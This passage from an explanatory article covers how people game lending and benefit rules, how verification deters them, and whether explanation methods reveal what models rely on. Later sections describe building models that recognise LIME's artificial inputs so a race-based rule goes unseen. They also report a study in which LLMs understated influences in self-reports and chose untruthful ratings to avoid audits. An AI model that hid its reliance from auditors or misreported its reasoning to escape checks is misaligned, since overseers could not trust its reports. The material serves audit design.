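These gains probably overstate the benefit in practice, because the simulated people had the kind of biases the second rule was designed for, whereas a real lender would have to estimate biases from observed behaviour. On three of the six data sets, the rule for biased people also did slightly better on rational people. The differences were under one point and may be noise, but the rule for rational people should have done better there, so it may not have been a strong baseline. The experiment shows that a wrong assumption about behaviour can make a rule perform much worse. It didn't test how real applicants behave, but Lv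 and colleagues cite 2025 user studies by Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh in which people departed substantially from the rational model.

Brückner and Scheffer later doubted the assumption themselves. In a 2012 paper with Kanzow, they argued that a rule designed for perfect responses is too cautious because people can't respond perfectly. Milli and colleagues report that the three preferred stable rules, like the thresholds from 0.6 to 0.7 in the example.

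### When the costs are unknown

The decider also has to know what faking costs. If it costs 4 per unit instead of 5, people can add 0.25 to their scores, and a threshold of 0.7 lets in unqualified people whose true scores are 0.45 or higher. If it costs more than 5, the same threshold shuts out some qualified people.

Hardt and colleagues tested how much such errors matter, using 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how hard it would be for spammers to change each of 15 features, rating adding words as easier than removing a web address, and designed a rule around those estimates. They then simulated spammers for whom the estimates were wrong, both in the difficulty of changing each feature and in the shape of the formula used to calculate difficulty. Their rule still beat a standard classifier once spammers did even a little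 gaming. Rough estimates may therefore be good enough, but Hardt and colleagues chose the size of the errors themselves, and all the spammers were simulated. The field experiment in Kenya later tested a rule of this kind on real people.

It is hard for a lender to learn from ordinary applications how difficult it is for people to change their figures, because it sees only what they submit after responding to its rule. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a decider that handles people one at a time and can revise its rule each time. The paper measures performance by *Stackelberg regret*, the number of extra mistakes the decider makes compared with the best fixed rule. This comparison takes into account that people would respond differently to another rule, as *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) explains.

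One of their methods occasionally accepts everyone for a round. Nobody then has a reason to change their features, so the decision-maker sees the unaltered ones. A lender that did this would learn a lot but also make some bad loans.

Hutton and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret grows in proportion to √(*T* log *N*), where *T* is the number of people and *N* the number of candidate rules. This is no worse than when nobody games. Going from a thousand candidate rules to a million multiplies regret by only about 1.4. But the result requires the decider to know which changes each person could make. They cite a 2023 result by Shao and colleagues showing that, without this knowledge, the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of candidate rules, so the same increase in rules multiplies it by a thousand.

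### When the best rule is hard to compute

Even a decider that knows all the costs may be unable to find the best rule. Hardt and colleagues proved that when costs can follow almost any pattern, finding a rule close to the best is NP-hard, even if the decider knows who is qualified. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

A common way around such problems is to look for a rule that is good enough. The decider starts with any rule, switches its decision on one kind of applicant whenever that reduces mistakes, and stops when no single switch helps. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that even finding such a rule is hard in general. The proof constructs populations in which finding one amounts to dividing a network in two so that moving any single point to the other side would not improve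 the division. Computer scientists already believed that no fast method could solve every case of that problem.

Both results concern the worst case, with costs constructed to make the problem hard. They don't apply to separable costs, for which the method of Hardt and colleagues is fast. A lender with a single score can also try every threshold. The problem is hard when each person can make their own set of changes and the decider can treat every combination of features differently. The results rule out a fast method that always works, but not one that works well on the costs a lender faces.

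Anagnostides and colleagues also ask how hard it is to find a stable rule, one that retraining would leave unchanged. They prove that it is hard in a version of strategic classification where the decider also influences the cost of faking, for example through checks and penalties. They leave the ordinary version open but suspect that it is easier.

Raising the cost of faking has a large practical advantage, though. If the lender in the threshold example could raise it from 5 to 50 per unit, nobody would add more than 0.02 to their score. A threshold of 0.52 would then keep out every unqualified applicant, and the social burden would fall from 0.20 to 0.02.

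## Verifying the inputs that are easy to fake

A decider can make faking harder by checking what people report. Lenders verify income, admissions offices check documents, tax authorities inspect returns, and some software scans résumés for hidden text. In the earlier loan example, nobody checked anything, so the applicant did best by overstating his assets. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that whether a feature is gameable depends as much on the checks around it as on the feature itself. Their 2026 results come from theorems and simulations of invented populations, and they have not tested real applicants.

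### How a check changes the price of faking

In their model, the lender announces how likely it is to detect a fake on each feature and what it does to people it catches. The price of faking feature *j* is then

*g* × *c*ⱼ/*w*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ × *L*

The first part is the cost of faking without checks, which is the number of points the applicant needs times the cost per point. The check adds the probability of detection, *p*ⱼ, times the applicant's loss if caught, *L*.

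The applicant in the example is 1 point short, and acceptance is worth 1 to him. Suppose the lender also imposes a penalty worth 1 on anyone it catches. Being caught then leaves him 2 worse off than if he had gone undetected, because he loses the loan and incurs the penalty.

| Way to gain one point | Price with no checks | Price at 5% detection | Price at 40% detection | Break-even detection rate |
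|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Overstate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 15% |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

At a 5% detection rate he still overstates his assets, but at 40% he earns the credential instead. Overstating assets saves him 0.4 compared with earning the credential, so the lender deters it once 2*p* reaches 0.4, which gives a break-even detection rate of 20%. Overstating income saves him 0.3, so its break-even rate is 15%.

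The lender has to reach both detection rates. If it checked only assets, the applicant would switch to overstating his income once the detection rate for assets passed 5%, because both fakes cost him 0.3 at that point.

The break-even detection rate depends on how far short the applicant is. Someone who is 2 points short would have to spend 1.2 on credentials, which is more than the loan is worth, so if he can't gain by faking, he will give up. Faking assets would still leave him 0.6 better off if he weren't caught, and the lender needs to detect 30% of such fakes to deter him. Deterring him keeps out a bad risk but doesn't gain the lender a better borrower. To deter everybody, the lender needs to detect a third of faked assets and a quarter of faked incomes. The hardest applicants to deter are about 1.7 points short, because the credentials they need would cost as much as the loan is worth.

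The weights also affect how much checking the lender needs. If it doubles the weight on assets and the applicant is still 1 point short, faking costs him only 0.1 before any checks, and the break-even rate rises from 20% to 25%. A lender should therefore choose its rule and its checks together. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, when costs are linear, the rule affects the checking problem only through what each person could gain by faking.

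Two lenders with the same rule and similar applicants can see opposite behaviour if one detects 5% of fakes and the other detects 40%. An auditor who estimates how easily people can fake a feature therefore needs to know how the lender checks it.

The model assumes that applicants know the detection rate. An applicant who thinks the rate on assets is 10% when it is 20% fakes anyway, so a lender that checks often gains by saying so. The model also assumes that a large fake is no easier to detect than a small one. If large fakes are easier to detect, applicants may spread a fake over several features. Suppose a lender detects 40% of one-point fakes but only 10% of half-point fakes. An applicant who fakes half a point on each of two features faces a 19% chance of detection (1 − 0.9²), less than half the risk of faking one point on a single feature.

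### Choosing whom to check

Earlier models of verification mostly dealt with which people to check. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) studied agencies that allocate help, such as housing for the homeless, based partly on what people say about themselves. In their model, lying has no downside unless the agency catches it through a check, which they call an audit.

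They prove that when everyone above a threshold gets help, the agency should choose whom to check at random, with the same probability for every successful applicant who could have gained by lying. If it checked one kind of lie less often, liars would choose that one. It can skip anyone whose claim is proved by existing records. Suppose 1,000 people could have gained by lying and the agency has staff to check 200 of them. Each faces a 20% chance of a check, so the fine must be at least four times the value of the help to make lying unprofitable.

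In *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Chen and colleagues added the possibility of real improvement. They found that when the fine is fixed in advance, checking accepted applicants at random, each with the same probability, is best both for a lender that wants profit and for one that wants as many people as possible to prefer improvement to lying. Even a profit-seeking lender may benefit from spending part of its checking budget on subsidies. In the loan example, 10% detection raises the cost of overstating assets to 0.4, and a subsidy of 0.2 would lower the cost of the credential to the same level, so the lender needs only half the detection rate it would need without the subsidy.

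Another early model, by Cezar, Raghunathan and Sarkar (2020), has a firm that designs its classifier and can also verify information, and some people find faking harder than others. Unlike all three, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the decider set a separate rate for each feature.

### Dividing checks among features

A lender with limited staff should raise the detection rate on each feature until one more unit of checking costs as much as the gaming it deters is worth. In symbols, the best rate satisfies

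*L* × *a*ⱼ × *m*ⱼ(*p*ⱼ*L*) = cost of one more unit of checking on feature *j*

where *a*ⱼ is the value of deterring one person and *m*ⱼ(*d*) measures how many people would gain *d* by faking the feature. The checks should go where a small increase would deter the most people, which may not be where individuals gain most from faking.

Suppose 50 applicants would overstate their income and 100 would overstate their assets without checks. In both groups, the number of applicants who would gain a given amount from faking falls linearly as the amount rises, reaching zero at a gain of 1. An applicant who is caught loses 2, and raising the detection rate for either feature by one percentage point costs the lender as much as it gains by deterring one person. The best detection rates are then 25% for income and 37.5% for assets, because another point deters more than one person below those rates and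 less than one above them.

At these rates, the lender deters three quarters of the people who would overstate their income and 94% of those who would overstate their assets. The rest still do so, because deterring them would cost the lender more than it is worth. Persistent gaming therefore doesn't prove that a system of checks is badly run.

Some gaming also remains because people differ in how much they lose if the lender catches them. Suppose everyone gains 0.4 by faking, and losses are spread evenly from 1 to 4. A detection rate of *p* deters those who would lose at least 0.4/*p*. A 10% rate deters almost nobody, and a 20% rate deters two thirds. The lender has to double the rate again, to 40%, to deter the last third, who have little to lose beyond the loan itself.

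These calculations count only the people who stop faking. A lender may also value catching those who continue, and this can move the best rates either way. Extra checks catch more of the people who still fake, but deterring someone is worth less when the lender already had a good chance of catching them. In the example with 150 would-be fakers, the best rates fall to about 23% and 33%.

### When the best division is too hard to find

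The calculation for the 150 applicants assumes that nobody switches to faking another feature when the lender checks one more often. If applicants can switch, the lender can deter an applicant only by checking every feature that applicant could profitably fake.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the problem is NP-hard if the total amount of checking has a fixed limit. In their construction, each person can fake either of two features, different people have different pairs, and the lender can check only some of the features often enough. The lender has to find the set of features that contains the most complete pairs. This is the densest *k*-subgraph problem, which is like finding the group of *k* people in a social network with the most friendships among them. With 30 features and enough staff to check 15, there are about 155 million sets to compare.

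The problem is no longer hard if the lender can buy unlimited checking at a fixed price per unit and only wants to deter gaming. It is also manageable when the lender checks only a few features, however many applicants it has, so a bank that verifies income and assets should have little difficulty. The hardness proof relies on people differing in which features they can fake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti leave open whether the problem stays hard when everyone faces the same costs of faking features.

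A lender also has to learn how much people gain by faking. It can't observe what the people it deterred would otherwise have done, so it has to try different rates of checking and compare the results. For a single feature, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the loss from these experiments grows with the square root of the number of applicants, *T*, when gains from faking are spread smoothly and large gains are rarer. When people cluster at particular gains, the worst-case loss grows with *T*^(2/3). For a million applicants, those terms are 1,000 and 10,000, before multiplying by unspecified constants.

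### False accusations

Checks sometimes accuse honest people. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, and the other half can fake their inputs to get approved at a cost of 0.2 but can't become qualified. Suppose also that the lender wrongly accuses honest applicants at a tenth of its detection rate. If being caught means a loss of 2, the unqualified applicants stop faking at a detection rate of 40%.

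| Detection rate | Qualified applicants wrongly accused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 2% | 59% |
| 40% | 4% | 98% |
| 70% | 7% | 96.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 95% |

Accuracy jumps when the checking rate reaches 40%, because faking stops there. Checking more than that only produces more false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy peaks at the lowest rate that deters gaming, provided that deterring it is better than not checking. Welfare, which also counts the harm to people wrongly accused, peaks at the same rate under a similar condition. In a simulation with more varied people, both the lender's results and welfare again rose and then fell as checking increased, but the rate that was best for the lender was higher than the rate that was best for welfare.

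A recent British case shows how badly checks can go wrong. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit, and it lost an estimated £270 million of it to fraud and error in 2024–25. It compared claims with the Home Office's airline data to find people who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the first full rollout, which began in August 2025, saved £60 million. But HMRC had dropped the pilot's early check against payroll records, and by October it had suspended payments on 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,000 of them (59%) were eligible.

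The National Audit Office also gives a lower figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants whose payments stopped without warning, but doesn't explain why the two figures differ. Its full report, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), finds that HMRC confirmed that 38% of the matches it investigated were ineligible, down from 54% in the pilot.

The 59% is the share of suspended claims that were eligible, while the accusation rates in the table are shares of all honest applicants, so the two aren't comparable. Even a check with a low accusation rate can produce mostly false accusations if nearly everyone it covers is honest.

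HMRC made these errors worse by stopping payments before hearing from the claimants. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* quotes an HMRC official, Athow, telling MPs that a match in the travel data "should only be the start of an enquiry". He acknowledged that HMRC had overlooked people who travel from Northern Ireland to Dublin Airport. Since March 2026, claimants have had a month to prove they are eligible before HMRC suspends payment.

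### Severe penalties with little detection

HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants by April 2026, compared with the £60 million it saved. A decision-maker has little financial reason to avoid false accusations when most of the harm falls on other people.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that deterrence depends only on the detection rate multiplied by the loss from being caught. If someone gains 0.4 by faking an input, a lender can deter them with 20% detection and a loss of 2, or with 5% detection and a loss of 8. The lender prefers the more severe penalty because fewer checks cost less and wrongly refuse fewer good customers.

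If the accusation rate is again a tenth of the detection rate, the lender wrongly accuses 20 of every 1,000 honest applicants under the milder policy and five under the harsher one. Their losses total 40 under either policy. But a penalty four times as large may do more than four times the harm, for example if it makes someone lose their home. If harm grows with the square of the loss, the total harm is 80 under the milder policy and 320 under the harsher one.

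When harm grows in this way, the loss that is best for society is

*L** = √[ 2(*q*α + *k*) / (*h**q*α) ]

where *q* is the share of applicants who are qualified, α is the ratio of false accusations to detections, *k* is the cost of full detection and *h* is the weight given to the harm. With *q* = 0.5, α = 0.1, *k* = 0.05 and *h* = 1, the best loss is 2. The gain from faking doesn't appear in the formula. If it doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the decider should double detection from 20% to 40% and leave the penalty alone. The law can push lenders in this direction by capping penalties, which forces them to check more.

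*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) argues against relying on penalties at all, because checks are sometimes wrong and large fines then hurt truthful people. It favors subsidies for real improvement, which governments could pay for. Subsidies don't risk punishing truthful people, but in the loan example, a subsidy without checks would have to cover 0.4 of the credential's 0.6 cost to make earning it as cheap as overstating assets. It would also do nothing about applicants who have no honest way to reach the threshold.

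### Features nobody can check

A lender may have no way to verify cash savings or assets held abroad. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik prove that if lying is free and nobody checks, a fixed rule gives people no reason to lie only if it ignores everything they report about themselves. If the lender can't verify assets, the applicant in the loan example can overstate them for 0.2, however carefully the lender checks his income.

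A lender that can't inspect an applicant's savings can sometimes use other records to check the figure he reports. For example, it may know enough about his past earnings to rule the figure out. If it can't check the figure, it has to ignore the feature, raise its threshold or tolerate some gaming.

Raising the threshold works only if honest people can report something that others would find too costly to fake. Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants are qualified and hold a certificate. The other 60 can falsely claim one at a cost of 0.5, and they all do, because acceptance is worth 1 to them. The lender can't demand more than a certificate, so if a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, it does best to refuse everybody. If checks caught 25% of false claims and anyone caught lost 2, only the 40 qualified people would claim the certificate, and the lender could accept them all as long as the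 checks never flagged an honest applicant. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that checking is most valuable for features like this one, which predict well, cost little to fake and have an upper limit.

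## Whether explanations find the reliance that matters

A lender can verify the right claims only if it knows which ones its model relies on. Supporters of using explanations as a security check argue that they show the lender this before anyone games the model, as they might have done for Cylance. Critics answer that explanations mostly describe how a model treats ordinary inputs, whereas people who game it send unusual ones, and that a model's builder can make its explanations misleading. The two sides disagree about whether the features an explanation ranks highly include the ones an attacker would change.

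### Values that no honest person reports

Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for each repaid loan the applicant reports on a form. Employment records, which the lender gets from employers, add 0.20 if poor and 0.80 if good. The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 0.50, and no past applicant reported more than five repaid loans.

Shuffling the loan counts among past applicants changes no one's score by more than 0.05. Applicants with poor employment records still score 0.25 or below and those with good records still score 0.80 or above, so no decision changes and the permutation importance is exactly zero. The feature's Shapley values are also small. Loan count accounts for at most 0.05 of the difference in score between any two past applicants, while employment can account for 0.60. But an applicant with a poor employment record who enters 30 as their loan count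 scores 0.50 and gets the loan, and every other applicant the lender has refused could do the same.

More data from honest applicants wouldn't help, because none of them would report 30. A search for the easiest change would find the weakness, but only if the auditor includes every value the form accepts, even those that never appear in past applications. The lender could then cap the count at five without changing any honest applicant's score.

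Explaining a gamed application reveals the model's reliance on the gamed feature much better than averaging explanations over honest applications. When the baseline is an accepted applicant who has repaid no loans, the false count of 30 repaid loans gets a Shapley value of 0.30. A lender that explains each new decision could notice a minor feature suddenly getting large Shapley values, though by then it would have made some bad loans.

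### Several inputs from one claim

Lenders often calculate several inputs from one reported figure. Suppose a model uses six inputs based on reported savings, including the total, the ratio to income and the number of months of rent the savings would cover. Going from no savings to ample savings adds 0.10 to the score through each of these inputs. The model also uses years in the current job, which can add 0.15 and is confirmed by the employer.

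An auditor who ranks the inputs one by one will put years in the job first, even though a single false statement about savings changes six inputs at once and adds 0.60. Shuffling one savings input at a time also misses this combined effect, because the other five still carry the information. The auditor should therefore group inputs by the claim they come from, then measure or change each group together.

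### How often attributions pick the right features

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP are among the most widely used attribution methods. To explain one decision, LIME creates many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The weights in that sum are the attributions.

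*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested LIME, SHAP and three other explanation methods on artificial data produced by known formulas. Each of the three tasks had 5,000 cases, divided into three classes. Each case had 20 features, but only five or six affected its class. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and explained its decisions on test cases that it classified correctly. The table shows the share of credit that went to features the formula doesn't use, next to the share they would get if all 20 features were credited equally.

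| Formula behind the data | Equal credit | SHAP | LIME | Katakam's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of five features | 75% | 16% | 17% | 7% |
| Curves and products of five features | 75% | 41% | 62% | 24% |
| Products and sums of six features | 70% | 50% | 63% | 40% |

LIME did well when the formula was a weighted sum, which is what it fits, and much worse otherwise. In the last task, only 37% of its six top-ranked features were among the six that mattered, compared with 30% for features picked at random.

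Despite these figures, the attributions may have described the networks accurately. Katakam compared the attributions with the formula behind the data. On the two harder tasks, the networks had fitted their training cases perfectly, including random errors in the labels, so they may have relied on irrelevant features. An auditor would want to know about this, since an applicant can exploit a mistaken reliance as easily as a sensible one.

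Katakam also compared the methods on real data about incomes and credit card defaults, by replacing each method's highest-ranked features with average values and retraining the model. The five methods performed nearly the same, and Katakam's own came last on the income data. So the artificial tasks are a reason to distrust the explanation of a single decision, but not a clear reason to prefer one method for ranking features overall.

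### Inputs that cannot occur

When LIME alters a file, or SHAP combines parts of two files, the result can be impossible, such as a salary higher than the applicant's total income. The training data contained no such file, so the model's output for it may have little to do with how the model treats real applicants, yet the explanation depends on that output.

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, studied this problem in network traffic, where clear rules limit what can occur. For example, the largest packet in a connection can't be smaller than the average one. They modified LIME to take categories such as the network protocol from real traffic and to correct any altered record that broke a rule. They compared the modified version with standard LIME on three kinds of model and four data sets,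 for a total of 12 comparisons.

In six of the comparisons, standard LIME selected the same top features on every run. The modified version's selections in those six overlapped by only 0.575 on average, where 1 means identical. Getting the same explanation twice is therefore weak evidence that it is right, because the agreement can come from how the method creates altered copies of the input.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also replaced top-ranked features with average values to test whether features with larger attributions changed the output more. The correlation between attribution and output change had opposite signs for standard and modified LIME in five of the 12 comparisons. For the neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07 with the modification. Similar controls changed SHAP's average correlation only from 0.63 to 0.62.

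The modified LIME isn't clearly better, since it was less repeatable and, for neural networks, its attributions were less related to the output. It both changed the sampling and corrected the records, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't measure how often the standard methods use impossible records.

They also tested whether LIME would point to features they had altered, which is closer to what an audit for gaming needs. The standard version ranked an altered feature first in 6.4% of cases, and the modified version in 15.2%. An altered feature was in the top three in only 20% of cases with the standard version and 38.4% with the modified one. An auditor who followed either version would usually start with the wrong feature.

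### Models built to mislead an explanation

A dishonest builder can also exploit an explanation method that runs the model on artificial inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) demonstrated this for both methods, and *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The builder trains a detector to distinguish real files from the altered copies that LIME creates. The model then uses the feature the builder wants to hide when the detector recognises a real file, and a harmless feature otherwise. LIME works mostly from altered copies, so it attributes the model's decisions to the harmless feature.

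Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a set of records about US defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. Their model decided purely by race. LIME attributed its decisions to irrelevant features in every case, while the model still judged real defendants by race. A company selling a credit model could use the same method to make a model that relies heavily on self-reported assets appear to rely on bank records.

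Searches for counterfactual explanations can also be manipulated. Many start from a refused file and change it in small steps until the model accepts it. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks on US crime data so that these searches found large changes when they started from real files, but small ones if the builder first shifted the file slightly in a particular way. With one search method, the shift cut the average distance between the original and accepted versions for the favoured group from 35.31 to 1.76, a factor of about 20. With three others, it cut the distance by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.5. The networks' accuracy stayed within 1% of normal.

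An auditor using such a search could conclude that the model is hard to game, even though anybody who learned the secret shift could game it easily. An exact search like that of Allagan and colleagues avoids this mistake where it is practical.

### Explaining decisions the model has already made

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose a method that never runs the model on artificial inputs. It uses a record of real cases and the decisions on them, hides a random selection of the features in each case, and learns to predict the decision from the rest:

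*C*(*x*) ≈ *F*( *G* + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) )

Here *C*(*x*) is the decision and *G* is the best guess before anything is known about the case. The sum covers the features that remain visible, and *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the amount that knowing feature *j*'s value adds to the guess. *F* turns the total into a probability. The feature with the largest absolute value of *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) counts as the most important for that case.

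Rawal and colleagues' method uses only a model's decisions about real people, so a deceptive model can't switch to its harmless rule. They ran ten experiments on deceptive models for credit scoring and criminal justice. The method ranked the hidden feature first in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment, and in 100% in six of them. LIME and SHAP ranked it first in at most 5% of explanations, except in one case, where they still ranked the decoy first more often than the hidden feature.

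However, the method can give credit to a feature that predicts a decision without affecting it. Suppose a model ignores reported assets and decides by income. If applicants with high incomes also tend to have large assets, the method gives assets credit because they help to predict the decision, although overstating them would not change it. The method can also miss a feature that does affect decisions. In the loan-count example, no past decision involves a count of 30, so no analysis of past decisions can show what effect that count has.

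Rawal and colleagues report one success that would count as a failure in an audit for gaming. They removed the correlation between age and diabetes from medical data and trained a model on the result. SHAP and LIME gave age some importance, while their own method gave it almost none. Their method's result is better for a scientist studying diabetes. But if changing a useless feature changes a model's output, people can exploit that dependence, and SHAP and LIME are designed to detect it.

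### Auditing one's own model and auditing somebody else's

Somebody has to build a detector for artificial files, because ordinary training doesn't produce one. A lender that wants to find the weaknesses in its own model has no reason to build one, so it can use LIME and SHAP without worrying much about deception. These methods may still miss unusual values or rank the wrong feature first. Deception becomes a risk again if the lender's own team builds the model and loses its bonus when the model fails an audit.

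A bank that buys a scoring model, or a regulator that inspects one, faces a greater risk because the seller gains from hiding a weakness and often decides how much access to give. Rawal and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act doesn't always let regulators test a system on new inputs. Auditors without that access often train a second model to imitate the original and explain the imitation instead.

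Rawal and colleagues tried this with data that the news organisation The Markup had collected about how Amazon ranks products. Their five imitations were correct on 69% to 72% of test cases, yet SHAP and LIME ranked the features noticeably differently depending on which imitation they explained. A company that dislikes the result of such an audit can therefore blame the choice of imitation.

People who receive explanations from a lender's website have even less information to judge them by. Suppose a lender secretly refuses everyone with a free email address. It tells a refused applicant who earns €30,000 that it requires at least €40,000, and tells an accepted applicant with the same income that anything over €25,000 is enough. Each explanation fits the facts its recipient can check, and the lender can invent another for every applicant, so nobody can detect the lie from a single explanation.

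Two applicants who differ only in their email addresses could expose a lender's hidden use of that feature by comparing results. Such pairs are hard to find, because outsiders don't know which feature the lender is hiding and the feature doesn't change every decision. If one pair in 25 got different decisions, testers would need about 113 pairs for a 99% chance of finding one, and finding none would not prove that the lender was honest. This is a reason to let a court or regulator see the information behind the explanation, as the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when a company claims a trade secret.

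An outside auditor is safest if she gets a copy of the model and runs it herself. She should also run it on past applications and compare the results with the decisions people received, in case the seller gave her a different model. If she has to test it through the seller's system, her test files should look like real ones and arrive among them, so that the seller can't identify them and treat them differently.

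### Asking a language model what it used

Language models increasingly help to assess written applications, and explanations are much easier to get from them because the auditor can ask the model which parts of a file influenced its answer. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate these self-reports are for five commercial models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. Each model answered 200 questions from each of four standard collections, then rated every factor in the question from 0 (no influence) to 1 (decisive). The researchers replaced or removed each factor in turn, usually in three ways, and recorded how often the answer changed.

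Each report's score was 1 minus the average squared difference between the ratings and the measured effects, so a perfect report would score 1. The average score was 0.965 for arithmetic problems, 0.783 for questions that require combining several paragraphs, 0.709 for questions about social stereotypes and 0.458 for yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge.

A model that rated every factor 0.5 would always score at least 0.75, because it could never be more than 0.5 away from the truth. On the last two collections, the models' average scores were below 0.75, so their reports were on average less accurate than a report with no information in it. Scores also varied greatly between models. On the yes-or-no questions, one DeepSeek model scored 0.861 and the lowest Qwen model scored 0.306.

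The questions about stereotypes are the closest to hiring because they describe people's identity, behaviour and qualifications. The models often understated the influence of identity. In one example, a man did better than a woman on the maths questions in an engineering interview, and a model picked him as the one who was good at maths. It rated the influence of gender as 0, but its answer changed when the researchers altered gender. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because swapping the two people's identities can also change which answer is correct.

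#### How the choice of checks affects the reports

Checking every factor takes many runs, so an auditor might concentrate on those the model rates as important. Zhang and colleagues show that this rewards a model for understating them. Suppose changing a factor alters the answer half of the time, and the auditor estimates this from *n* runs. If the model gives a rating of *r*, its expected penalty when the auditor checks the factor is

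(*r* − 0.5)² + 0.25/*n*

The second term comes from chance variation in the estimate, and with three runs it is about 0.083. A truthful model therefore loses about 0.083 on average each time the auditor checks a factor. A model that rates every factor 0 loses nothing, because the auditor then doesn't check any factors.

Checking factors at random removes this incentive. A rating of 0 then incurs a penalty of 0.333 per check, compared with 0.083 for a truthful rating, and the model can't avoid checks by changing its ratings. An auditor can also make some of the checks at random and direct the rest at the highly rated factors.

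Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a simulated agent designed only to maximize its score. When the ratings determined which factors were checked, the agent gave 36.9% of factors a rating of 0 to avoid checks and rated the rest truthfully. When checks were random, all its ratings were truthful. When 10% of the checks were random and the rest followed the ratings, about 98% of its ratings were truthful.

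The share needed can be higher than 10%. With two factors that each change the answer half the time, and three runs per check, the break-even share under their formula is 25%. Below that, rating both factors 0 beats rating them truthfully. A smaller share was enough in their data partly because many factors changed the answer either always or never, which leaves no chance variation to avoid.

Real language models behaved less strategically than the simulated agent. When they could see the expected reward for each possible report, they nearly always chose the most rewarding one, truthful or not. When they had only a description of the checks, they followed the incentive much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their behavior moved in the predicted direction, though not consistently.

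For now, mistaken self-reports are probably a bigger problem than strategic ones. One model's self-report attributed its answer to one of ten paragraphs, although removing or altering any of the ten changed the answer. Random checks also catch mistakes like this. In an audit for gaming, the checks should also favour features that applicants can easily change, regardless of the model's self-report.

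### Changing the feature and watching the decision

Whatever the explanations show, an auditor should therefore change each feature that looks easy to fake and count how many refusals flip. She should change all the inputs that depend on the same claim together, try every kind of value the form accepts, and send the changed applications through the whole decision process, including any checks on the claims. This test doesn't depend on an attribution method, and it would have caught the false loan count and the six savings inputs. It also works on language models without relying on what they report about themselves.

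Direct testing takes many more runs when people can change several features at once. With 30 features and ten possible values for each, the auditor needs 300 runs per application to try every single change, 43,500 to try every pair and about 4 million to try every set of three. Explanation could be useful here if she could use it to choose which combinations to try first.

An experiment could measure how much security explanation adds. Researchers could give several teams of auditors the same models, number of test runs and information about who controls each feature and how difficult or expensive it is to change. Half of the teams would also get attributions. Some models would contain a planted weakness, some would have only weaknesses from ordinary training, and a few would be built to produce misleading explanations. Each team would fix the weaknesses it found. Other people who hadn't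 seen the audits would then try to game the repaired models on a fixed budget.

The comparison should use the amount attackers have to spend for each decision they change. Counting the weaknesses each team finds would be misleading, because a team could find nine and miss the one that is cheapest to exploit. If models repaired using attributions cost no more to game than the others, direct tests would be a better use of auditors' time. If they cost more only when nobody had tried to mislead the explanation, attributions would be worth having for a lender's own models but not for the ones it buys.

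## Whether disclosing the rule increases gaming

Lenders that keep their rules secret assume that applicants would game a published rule more. Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy can also reduce a lender's accuracy, but they simulated the applicants. Testing how real people respond requires showing a working rule to some of them, hiding it from others and comparing the results. Researchers did this in Kenya in 2019 and early 2020. Studies from Colombia and Indonesia add evidence from poverty programmes in which officials or households learned something about how the government decides who gets help.

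### The phone experiment in Kenya

Keeping a scoring rule secret doesn't always stop people from gaming it. In Kenya, lending apps score people by how they use their phones, and about 27% of adults had one of these small loans outstanding in 2018. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a man had used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out its rule, and taken $30,000 in a day.

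Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app to resemble the lenders' apps (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025). Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid cash rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app ran in the background and recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as how many calls a person made, when they sent texts and how often they charged the battery.

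Every Wednesday, participants received a new challenge that explained how they could earn money that week. They had to opt in before seeing it, so nobody could refuse a challenge for being too hard. They could still fail to upload their data at the end of the week, and the analysis leaves out anyone who did. The online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, gives a timeline of 27 weeks. The first 19 were for measuring how people normally used their phones and how much they would change that use for money, and the last eight were for testing complete decision rules.

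### Measuring what each behaviour costs to change

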